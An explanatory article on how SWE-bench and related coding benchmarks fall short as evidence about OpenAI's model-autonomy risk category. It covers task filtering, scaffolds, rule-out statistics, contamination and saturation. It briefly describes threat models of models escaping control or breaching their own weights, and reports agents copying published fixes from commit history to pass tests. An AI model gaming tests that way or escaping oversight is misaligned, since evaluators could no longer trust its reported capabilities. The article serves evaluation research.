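# Why static benchmarks cover only part of AI autonomy, and which evaluations can complement them

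## What a static benchmark is, and what an autonomy risk category asks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. A static benchmark has fixed tasks, fixed environments and a fixed grading rule, so that every model faces the same test. Companies that build large language models publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Some also use the scores to judge whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI has used SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, for this purpose, and in August 2024 it warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the risk being assessed.

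### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act. The model proposes a command or a file edit, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This loop runs until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. The software is called a scaffold, though some developers call it a harness. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold called SWE-agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks code for errors, and a tool that searches a directory for a piece of text.

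A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The default leaderboard on the SWE-bench website now compares models using the same small scaffold. This makes their scores comparable but doesn't show how much a better scaffold would improve any of them.

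### One task, from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An issue is a bug report or a feature request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. After this and a check for installation errors, 2,294 tasks remained.

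One of them comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the maintainers' solution or the tests. It has to find the fault and edit the files, and its edits make up a patch.

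The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed on the old code and passed after the maintainers fixed it. In the sympy task, the test checks that kernS now returns the right expression for the input in the report. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the maintainers' fix, so they can detect whether the model's patch breaks something that used to work. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

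A good part of the work is finding the right place to edit. The issue averages 195 words and the codebase about 438,000 lines, while the human fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores have since risen considerably. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that models had gone from 40% to over 80% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for fairness. The benchmark is static in the sense that model developers report their scores on fixed sets of tasks, although Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method could keep supplying new ones.

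### Model autonomy as a risk category

A risk category is a type of possible severe harm that a developer tracks, with risk levels that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The framework dealt with catastrophic risk, meaning damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, or the death or severe injury of many people.

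Autonomy, the ability to carry a task through without human help, is not itself a harm. OpenAI tracked it because it would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to circumstances and evades attempts to shut it down. The company also considered it a precondition for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control, to improve itself or to acquire resources. The framework graded autonomy in four levels, here in paraphrase:

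| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | Reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources; or, with basic scaffolding, carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial repository |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
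| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction; or escape under prevailing security; or conduct AI research with full autonomy |

These levels had consequences. OpenAI committed itself to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, stood at Medium or below, and to develop a model further only if that risk stood at High or below. (The later *Preparedness Framework* works with High and Critical thresholds.)

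A model can reach the Medium level in either of two ways. One is to "robustly complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources", and OpenAI's examples are renting a cloud server and completing a job on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. The other is to execute "well-specified coding tasks on a standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository". SWE-bench is relevant to the coding criterion, and its tasks are mostly harder than the definition requires because its repositories are real and large. It provides almost no evidence about the other criterion, since no SWE-bench task has the agent pay for a server or deal with a client.

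A sample scorecard in the same framework, with placeholders for results, shows what a fuller set of tests might contain. It lists buying server space, finding and completing freelance jobs, exploiting flaws in a reward signal, long research-engineering projects, and breaking through the defences around the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Only the research-engineering test is close to what SWE-bench measures.

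OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the Medium risk level and had found that many of its tasks were unfair to the agent. It had 93 developers screen a large sample of the tasks, and in August 2024 it released the result as SWE-bench Verified. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluations built on static datasets "are inherently limited". It said that SWE-bench tests only a small part of what Medium autonomy involves, so evaluators need to use it alongside other tests. Screening could not fix this because it removes bad tasks without adding new kinds of task.

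The point applies beyond OpenAI and SWE-bench. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, says that such evaluations cannot serve every purpose. It still recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which seems right.

### From a score to a claim about harm

Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity for testing traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models, defining it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct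 validity.

SWE-bench does well by that standard, since real users filed its issues and real maintainers accepted the repairs. But construct validity depends on the claim as well as the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) tells evaluators to first decide whether their claim concerns a criterion (roughly, an outcome they can observe) or a construct (an abstract ability they must infer). Brand and Denain judge that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. That claim closely matches what the tasks test. Claiming that a model has reached Medium autonomy requires more inference, and claiming that it could contribute to a catastrophe requires more still.

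Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so they accept some distance between the test and the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how this works for biological weapons. Nobody can run a trial in which an amateur builds such a weapon, but evaluators can use a proxy task, testing whether a model helps an amateur answer a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make the reasoning behind such proxies explicit. Its template for cyberattacks starts from the harm and identifies routes to it, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It then derives proxy tasks from each route and connects those tasks to test results. Where a test result stands in for a claim about the real world, the template records the assumption that the tasks and test conditions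 are representative.

Three inferences connect a SWE-bench score to a conclusion about harm. The first, from these tasks to software engineering in general, assumes that the tasks resemble the rest of the work, that the hidden tests show whether a solution is correct, and that the scaffold lets the model use its abilities. The second, from software engineering to autonomous action, assumes that a model which fixes code on request can also set its own intermediate goals, obtain money and computers, and recover from its mistakes when nobody has written the problem down for it. Coding skill must help with some of this, since renting a server mostly involves issuing commands. How much it helps with the rest is an empirical question that SWE-bench has no tasks to answer. The third, from autonomous action to harm, assumes a threat model, which is an account of who or what would use the ability,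 for what purpose, and why existing defences would not stop it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers who base a safety claim on evaluations should have to publish assumptions of this kind and defend them before outside experts. They think developers may be able to defend them for human misuse, because evaluators can try to think of everything an attacker would. They are much more doubtful about dangers from a model acting on its own, since it might find routes that no human evaluator considered.

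### Rule-in and rule-out

How much these assumptions matter depends on whether the evidence is used to rule a capability in, by showing that a model has it, or to rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure puts no upper bound on it. A different prompt, scaffold or round of training might have produced a success.

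For example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the original 5% was far below what the model could do.

Some benchmark failures are caused by the test rather than the model. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user asks why the code ignores a certain setting. The hidden test passes only if the agent's patch issues a warning with one exact wording. The maintainers settled on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see, so failing the test is not evidence that the agent is unable to fix the issue.

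The two directions also require different things of the chain:

| Inference | Assumed when ruling in | Assumed when ruling out |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks to software engineering | The successes are genuine | The tasks cover the rest of the work, and evaluators drew out the model's full ability |
| Software engineering to autonomous action | Coding skill is enough for autonomous action | Autonomous action is impossible without coding skill |
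| Autonomous action to harm | Autonomy is enough to make the harm possible | The harm is impossible without autonomy |

If an agent rents a server unaided, that one success shows it can, and no representative sample of tasks is needed. Showing that it can do so "robustly" takes repeated trials. Anthropic notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Failures, by contrast, count against a model only on the tasks it tried. The "or" in OpenAI's Medium level makes it even harder to show that a model falls below that level, because an evaluator must rule out both halves of the definition, whereas establishing either half is enough to show that the model has reached it. A poor SWE-bench score doesn't show that a model can't rent a server or complete a freelance job. It doesn't even rule out the coding half, because a model that fails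 in a repository of 438,000 lines may succeed in a toy one.

Even with the right tasks, it can take many trials to show that a capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether the true success rate lies below some threshold *p*₀, given *n* independent trials. If the true rate were *p*₀, the chance that every trial fails would be (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*₀. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at that level takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Rates this low can matter, since someone who can make a thousand independent attempts at a 0.5% chance will almost certainly succeed at least once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities rest on too few trials for the policy claims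 attached to them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly finds that if the true rate of a harmful behaviour is low enough, no run of clean results within a realistic budget can certify its absence.

Rule-out may still be possible. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), such an argument must also show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them, that such training reliably brings out abilities a model has, and that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use. This may be a reasonable case for a weak model, but it assumes that a model must be able to do the proxy tasks to cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could justify that assumption for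 autonomous systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet, in general, rule out a given harmful capability.

Unless OpenAI relied on safeguards to reduce the risk, its release rule required it to show that a model had not reached High autonomy, the level at which a model can do open-ended machine-learning research in a production codebase. Neither resolving every issue in SWE-bench nor missing many of them would show whether a model can do such research.

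## How task selection narrows what SWE-bench measures

To grade a programming task automatically, evaluators need a codebase that still installs, a written description of the problem, and tests that can check whether a solution works. A lot of software work lacks at least one of these. SWE-bench's range is narrow largely because it includes, for good reasons, only tasks that have all three.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 500 tasks

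Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 projects from among the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They favoured popular projects because these tend to have good documentation, clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests. The 12 include Django (a framework for building websites), matplotlib (a plotting library) and pytest (a tool for running tests). The main users of such software are programmers, who are probably better than most people at describing a bug. The selection leaves out every other programming language, the private code inside companies, and the many projects with thin documentation and few tests.

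SWE-bench's filter reduced 93,139 pull requests to the 11,407 that had been merged, had resolved an issue and had changed tests. It removed abandoned attempts, but also work that nobody had filed an issue about and work that developers rarely write tests for, such as documentation or server configuration. Brand and Denain argue that this filter heavily favours small, isolated bugs.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests, which cut the 11,407 candidates to 2,294. About half of the candidates failed to install or run. The researchers also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the human solution introduced, since an agent couldn't guess its name. New features usually come with new functions that their tests call, so this rule must have removed many tasks that involved adding features.

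The filters also changed the balance between projects. Django and matplotlib each supplied about 18% of the pull requests, but Django ended up with 37% of the tasks and matplotlib with 8%.

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI drew 1,699 of the tasks at random. Three of its 93 developers rated each one for how vague the issue was and whether the tests might reject a correct solution. One severe rating was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vagueness and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI thought this was probably overzealous but preferred to be confident in the remaining tasks.

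About 539 tasks passed the filtering. To get down to 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, and picked the rest at random. Even so, the final set has only 45 tasks that would take an hour or more by the developers' estimates, down from about 377 (22.2%) of the 1,699 tasks before filtering. About 12% of these long tasks passed the filtering, compared with about 37% of shorter ones, probably because a bigger change involves more decisions, and the tests may depend on decisions that the issue doesn't specify.

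OpenAI's screening made the scores fairer. GPT-4o's scores rose within individual difficulty groups as well as overall, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. But it also left a smaller share of long tasks than the original benchmark had.

### What the 500 tasks contain

Developers estimated that 196 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take under 15 minutes, 259 would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 would take more than an hour. They expected only three of those 45 to take more than four hours.

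In a June 2025 analysis of the set for Epoch AI, a research institute, Brand and Denain report that the human fix changes an average of 5 lines in the shortest group of tasks, 14 in the middle group and 50 in tasks that take one to four hours. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 tasks that need a change of only one or two lines. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, feature requests 9%, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) 4%.

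Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and a few concern the move from Python 2 to Python 3. Since all of this code is public, models have probably seen much of it in training, which may make it easier for them to work with than unfamiliar code of the same size.

The time labels are rough estimates for an engineer who can work out the solution. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the labels. But the labels do increase with the amount of code changed, so they are more useful for separating small tasks from large ones than for estimating how long either takes.

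### How the mix determines the score

A benchmark score is a weighted average. If *w* is the share of tasks in each group and *p* is the model's pass rate on that group, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

A model's overall score depends on its pass rate in each group of tasks, which its scaffold also affects, and on how many tasks people selected for each group. Only 45 of the 500 tasks are in the longest group, so a model that fails all of them and passes everything else scores 91%.

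A less extreme case shows how much the weights matter. Take a hypothetical model that passes 95% of short tasks, 85% of medium ones and 40% of long ones, and compare its score on SWE-bench Verified with its score on a mix in which most tasks take over an hour:

| Estimated time | Pass rate | Share of Verified | Points | Share of other mix | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 95% | 39.2% | 37.2 | 10% | 9.5 |
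| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 85% | 51.8% | 44.0 | 30% | 25.5 |
| Over 1 hour | 40% | 9.0% | 3.6 | 60% | 24.0 |
| Score | | | about 85 | | 59 |

The model is equally capable in both columns. The 85% figure would badly mislead a company whose work looked like the second mix.

Real results show the same effect. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated in September 2026, gives pass rates by estimated task time for 88 combinations of model and scaffold. Inkling Small scores 82.2% overall and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 79.6%, but on tasks estimated to take over an hour, Inkling Small passes only about 42% and Sonnet 5 about 76%. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, Sonnet 5 would lead instead, with about 77% to Inkling Small's 59%. The reversal is unusually large because Sonnet 5 does almost as well on long tasks as on the others.

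The shortage of long tasks affects the scores of the best current models less. Claude Opus 5, which leads the Vals AI table with 97%, also passes about 91% of the tasks over an hour, and the heavier weights would lower its score only to about 94%. It and several other models passed all three tasks of more than four hours, but this is very little evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 37% on such tasks would pass all three about 5% of the time.

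Reweighting also can't help with kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out, because they have no pass rate to reweight. Suppose half of the work an evaluator cares about is of a kind that SWE-bench Verified doesn't contain. Even if Opus 5 passed exactly 97% of the other half, its success rate over all the work could be anywhere from 48.5% to 98.5%. Narrowing that range requires either tests of the missing work or good reasons to think that success on the tested work predicts success on the rest.

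### The same tasks with a different scaffold

Early results show that pass rates on the same tasks can vary widely with the setup around the model. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset, in a setup that was hardly an agent. A retrieval program selected files from the repository for the prompt, and the model had to write its patch without searching further or running anything. Jimenez and colleagues found that one version of this retrieval missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. With CodeR, a more capable scaffold, GPT-4 solved 28.3%.

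Later models need less scaffolding. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line Python scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified.

The choice of scaffold still matters, though less predictably, so no single correction can convert scores from one scaffold to another. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a plain terminal scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the terminal and 54.7% in Codex. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, higher than the full model's score in the terminal. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and only 76.4% with Codex.

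Brand and Denain add that developers can tune a scaffold to SWE-bench Verified in ways that may not help with other work. A narrow set of tasks can therefore affect which tools people build and which abilities they measure.

### What the set leaves out

A small medical practice might ask an agent to build and run an online booking service, saying it wants fewer missed appointments. The agent would have to work out whether that calls for reminders, deposits or a different calendar, and perhaps whether software is the right solution at all. OpenAI's developers deliberately screened out vague requests like this because an automatic grader can't mark answers to unclear questions.

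Next, the agent has to design the service by deciding what to store about each patient, how to divide up the program, and which existing software to rely on. In a SWE-bench repository, the maintainers made the equivalent decisions years ago, and the agent works within them. The agent never starts a new system, and only 9% of the tasks in the set are feature requests.

The service then has to be deployed to a server, send real messages and keep running when something breaks. In SWE-bench, nobody deploys the agent's patch or watches how the patch behaves with users.

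Some mistakes also take days to show. The agent might store appointment times without a time zone, build several features on top of that, and notice the mistake only when the clocks change. It then has to trace the problem to its earlier decision and repair everything that depends on it. But the Vals AI runs with Opus 5 averaged under ten minutes and about 1.1 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) offers 20 much longer tasks, on which agents averaged 27.2 million tokens per attempt. In June 2026, the best coding agents solved fewer than 30% of them.

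Poor structure can also accumulate in code. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard tracks whether code becomes bloated or repetitive across 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved about 16% of the checkpoints on its strict measure. Agents don't face this problem in SWE-bench, because every task starts from the maintainers' code rather than the agent's previous patch.

Work on the booking service also involves other people. A receptionist asks for changes, another developer edits the same files, and a reviewer objects to how the agent handles patient data. In SWE-bench, the agent works alone from a fixed report. Deng and colleagues designed their benchmark to be more realistic, but even they leave code review, conflicting edits and work with other agents or people to future research.

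An agent that fixes bugs well may also be good at much of the work SWE-bench leaves out, but when researchers have tested agents on longer or more open-ended tasks, scores have often been far lower.

### What wider sets change

Several newer benchmarks drop some of SWE-bench's filters and keep others. SWE-bench's multilingual leaderboard uses tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro uses larger changes and some private code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires agents to rebuild entire programs.

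| | Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 tasks | 1,865 tasks | 200 tasks |
| Source of the software | 42 popular repositories | 23 public repositories and 18 from startups | Open-source programs |
| Source of the task | Past issues | Past code changes, described by people | An existing program |
| Starting point | Existing code | Existing code | No code |
| How the agent learns the goal | Issue | Problem statement and added requirements | Documentation and a working copy |
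| What decides success | Tests | Tests | Tests |

SWE-bench Multilingual makes the smallest change. It averages about seven tasks per repository and covers languages including Java, Go, Rust and PHP. It still draws on popular repositories, and each task was checked for a well-defined problem and unambiguous tests. A high score is good evidence that a model can fix bugs in languages other than Python, but little evidence that it can design or deploy software.

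In SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues exclude fixes of ten lines or fewer. Their reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. They limit each repository to 100 tasks so that no project dominates the way Django does in the original. They published 731 tasks and kept the other 1,134 private, including 276 from startups whose code they bought. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the startup tasks and 25.9% of the public ones, even though the public run had a tight cost limit. Results on well-known public code may therefore overstate how well a model would do inside a company, though the startup tasks may simply be harder.

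SWE-bench Pro has more room for new features because its task descriptions name any function that the tests call and the agent has to create. People also write a list of requirements based on the human solution and the tests. In one task, the agent adds Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements specify which function to write, which file to put it in, and that the code should log a warning and skip the book if a search returns more than one result. A developer on the real project would have had to decide how to handle multiple results or ask someone.

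When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when a name or detail differs from the original. The models may also have misjudged what the maintainers wanted, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, Pro's tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified but depend just as much on someone having settled the goal in advance.

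*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people write DeepSWE's problems and tests for real repositories, rather than taking them from past changes. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language called ABS so that users can select every second or third item in a list. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, and GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks. Writing tasks from scratch allows larger features than past pull requests happen to supply. But the instruction in the ABS example is still precise, and the agent still adds to a codebase that someone else designed.

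In ProgramBench, the agent must design the software itself. It receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. It can run the program as often as it likes but can't inspect the contents of the program file. It then chooses a programming language, organises the code and writes a replacement. The programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video.

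To grade the result, Yang and colleagues had an AI agent explore each original program and write tests of its visible behaviour, such as the text it prints or the files it creates. The median task has 770 tests. Because the tests compare only the programs' behaviour, the agent being evaluated can structure its program completely differently from the original and still pass. This avoids the problem with new function names that led Jimenez and colleagues to remove so many features.

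None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. With the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, it scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified in the Vals AI results. The comparison is a little unfair, because passing every one of hundreds of tests is a harsh standard. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all only 46% of the time. But Opus 4.7 rarely reached even 95%, so strict grading explains only part of the gap.

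The agents also worked in ways that SWE-bench would not show. GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all of its code at once. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals. Most of these solutions put their code in one to three files. Time limits rarely explain these patterns, since the agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs.

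ProgramBench still doesn't grade the design directly. A program can pass while being slow, wasteful of memory or hard to maintain. The agent has to discover much of the goal, but the goal is clearer than it would be for new software, because the agent can run the original program to see how it handles unusual inputs.

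## What happens to a fixed, public task set over time

SWE-bench's tasks stay the same after publication, but developers keep training new models, so the same score can mean something different over time. This can happen through contamination, when answers enter a model's training data; optimisation, when developers train on tasks that resemble the test; or saturation, when models pass so many tasks that their scores can barely rise. Each can occur without the others. For example, a secret test can saturate, and a model can do well by practising on similar tasks without having seen the answers.

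### Contamination

Because SWE-bench's code is public, a model may have been trained on an issue, the maintainers' fix and the tests before an evaluator gives it the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other ways public tasks reach models, including fine-tuning sets and prompt libraries.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem), GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It noted that the code it was given might be slightly older, and added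 the parameter. A developer with only the issue and the repository would have had little reason to choose that name.

OpenAI then checked the whole set by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the human fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much new information about the task the answers contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

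All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for checking Django usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of astropy, an astronomy library.

OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates it with a similar method, giving a model a task's ID and a few details from the issue but no code. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and could recall part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing because the higher one includes weaker evidence, such as naming the right file or function, which a good engineer could sometimes guess from the issue.

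A model that has seen an answer might have solved the task anyway, so these percentages don't show how much contamination raises scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the scores of ten leading systems without the contaminated tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fall by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, they fall by up to 55.9%. The drop on Verified is largest for tasks estimated to take one to four hours, where all ten systems lose more than 20%. There are only 42 such tasks, but they are the most informative about autonomous work.

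Other researchers compare results on older and newer tasks, and their findings vary a lot:

- *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) reports a drop of 15–20% on code-generation problems released after models' training data ends.
- *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) finds pass rates only 3.5% lower on average for data-science questions posted after June 2024. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%.
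- *InteractBench* (2026) tests six models on competitive programming and finds no sudden drop on newer problems.
- *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs fixed after their release than on older ones.

All of these comparisons have weaknesses. *DSEffi-Bench* has only 96 newer tasks, and models released in 2026 have probably trained on many questions from after June 2024. The newer compiler bugs may have been easier, and for one of the two scaffolds, experts rejected every patch that had passed the tests. Still, the results suggest that no single discount will correct all coding scores for contamination. SWE-bench Verified is probably among the worse cases, because its fixes are old and come from very well-known projects.

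Developers can also look for contamination in the patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' patches with the human ones and finds that few of the added lines match, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely. But this check would miss a case like edit_only, where remembering one name was enough. Anthropic screens for memorised problems and said that Claude Opus 4.7 still beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench evaluations after those problems were removed. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic didn't say which problems it had flagged or what score remained, so outsiders can't check the claim.

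### Copying answers during the test

An agent that can look up a fix doesn't need to have memorised it. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index for this reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. After Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

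*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. About a third of the 351 successes had therefore depended on copying, and the model could apparently have solved the rest without it.

Evaluators can stop this kind of copying fairly easily. Dan and colleagues remove later changes from the repository's history and let the agent's computer connect only to the model. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training.

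### Optimisation

The method used to build SWE-bench also produces training material. Each task has an issue, a repository and tests that fail before the issue is fixed and pass afterward, so a developer can let a model attempt the task and reinforce whatever led to a pass. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that collected over 21,000 such tasks for training and testing agents. *SWE-Future* (2026) describes another system, SWE-Factory, that builds tasks of the same form.

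This kind of training can make a model better at fixing bugs it has never seen, so it isn't cheating. But bug-fixing may improve faster than the work SWE-bench leaves out, such as designing a system or working with other people. SWE-bench scores would then be weaker evidence about that other work than they were for earlier models.

Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.5 shows how optimisation differs from contamination. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company trained the model on the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. It then reported results from a semi-private set it hadn't trained on. The model hadn't learned the answers to those puzzles, but it had practised on many like them. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem than the same score from a model without that practice.

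The private part of SWE-bench Pro helps separate the two processes. In 2025 the best model that Deng and colleagues tested solved 17.8% of the tasks from startups' private code. By September 2026 the top scores on the leaderboard of Scale AI, where they built the benchmark, were 51.5% on those tasks and 61.5% on the public ones. Models are unlikely to have trained on the startups' fixes, so leaked answers probably explain little of the rise on the private tasks. Better general ability, practice on similar tasks and better scaffolds could all have contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did.

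### Saturation

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, the company withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

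Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising too, and the best had reached 97% by September 2026. Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats it only as a link to earlier work.

A score of 97% is surprisingly high, because OpenAI found in February that about 82 of the 500 tasks had flaws that it believed made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. A model that scores 97% fails only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. The model may have remembered details that the tests required, or inferred them from each project's conventions. OpenAI may also have been too pessimistic about some of the tasks.

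A fixed task set can saturate even without leaks or faulty tests. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and prevented agents from looking up fixes. Claude Opus 5 then solved all but four of the remaining 642 (99.4%). Two models with scores this high could still perform very differently on a project lasting several weeks.

Dan and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark is still useful, and for many purposes it is. On the 51 hardest tasks in their set, systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%, which helps a company choose among cheaper models. If a new version of an agent fails a task that every recent system solves, it probably has a fault worth investigating. Neither use helps establish how dangerous the most capable model might be.

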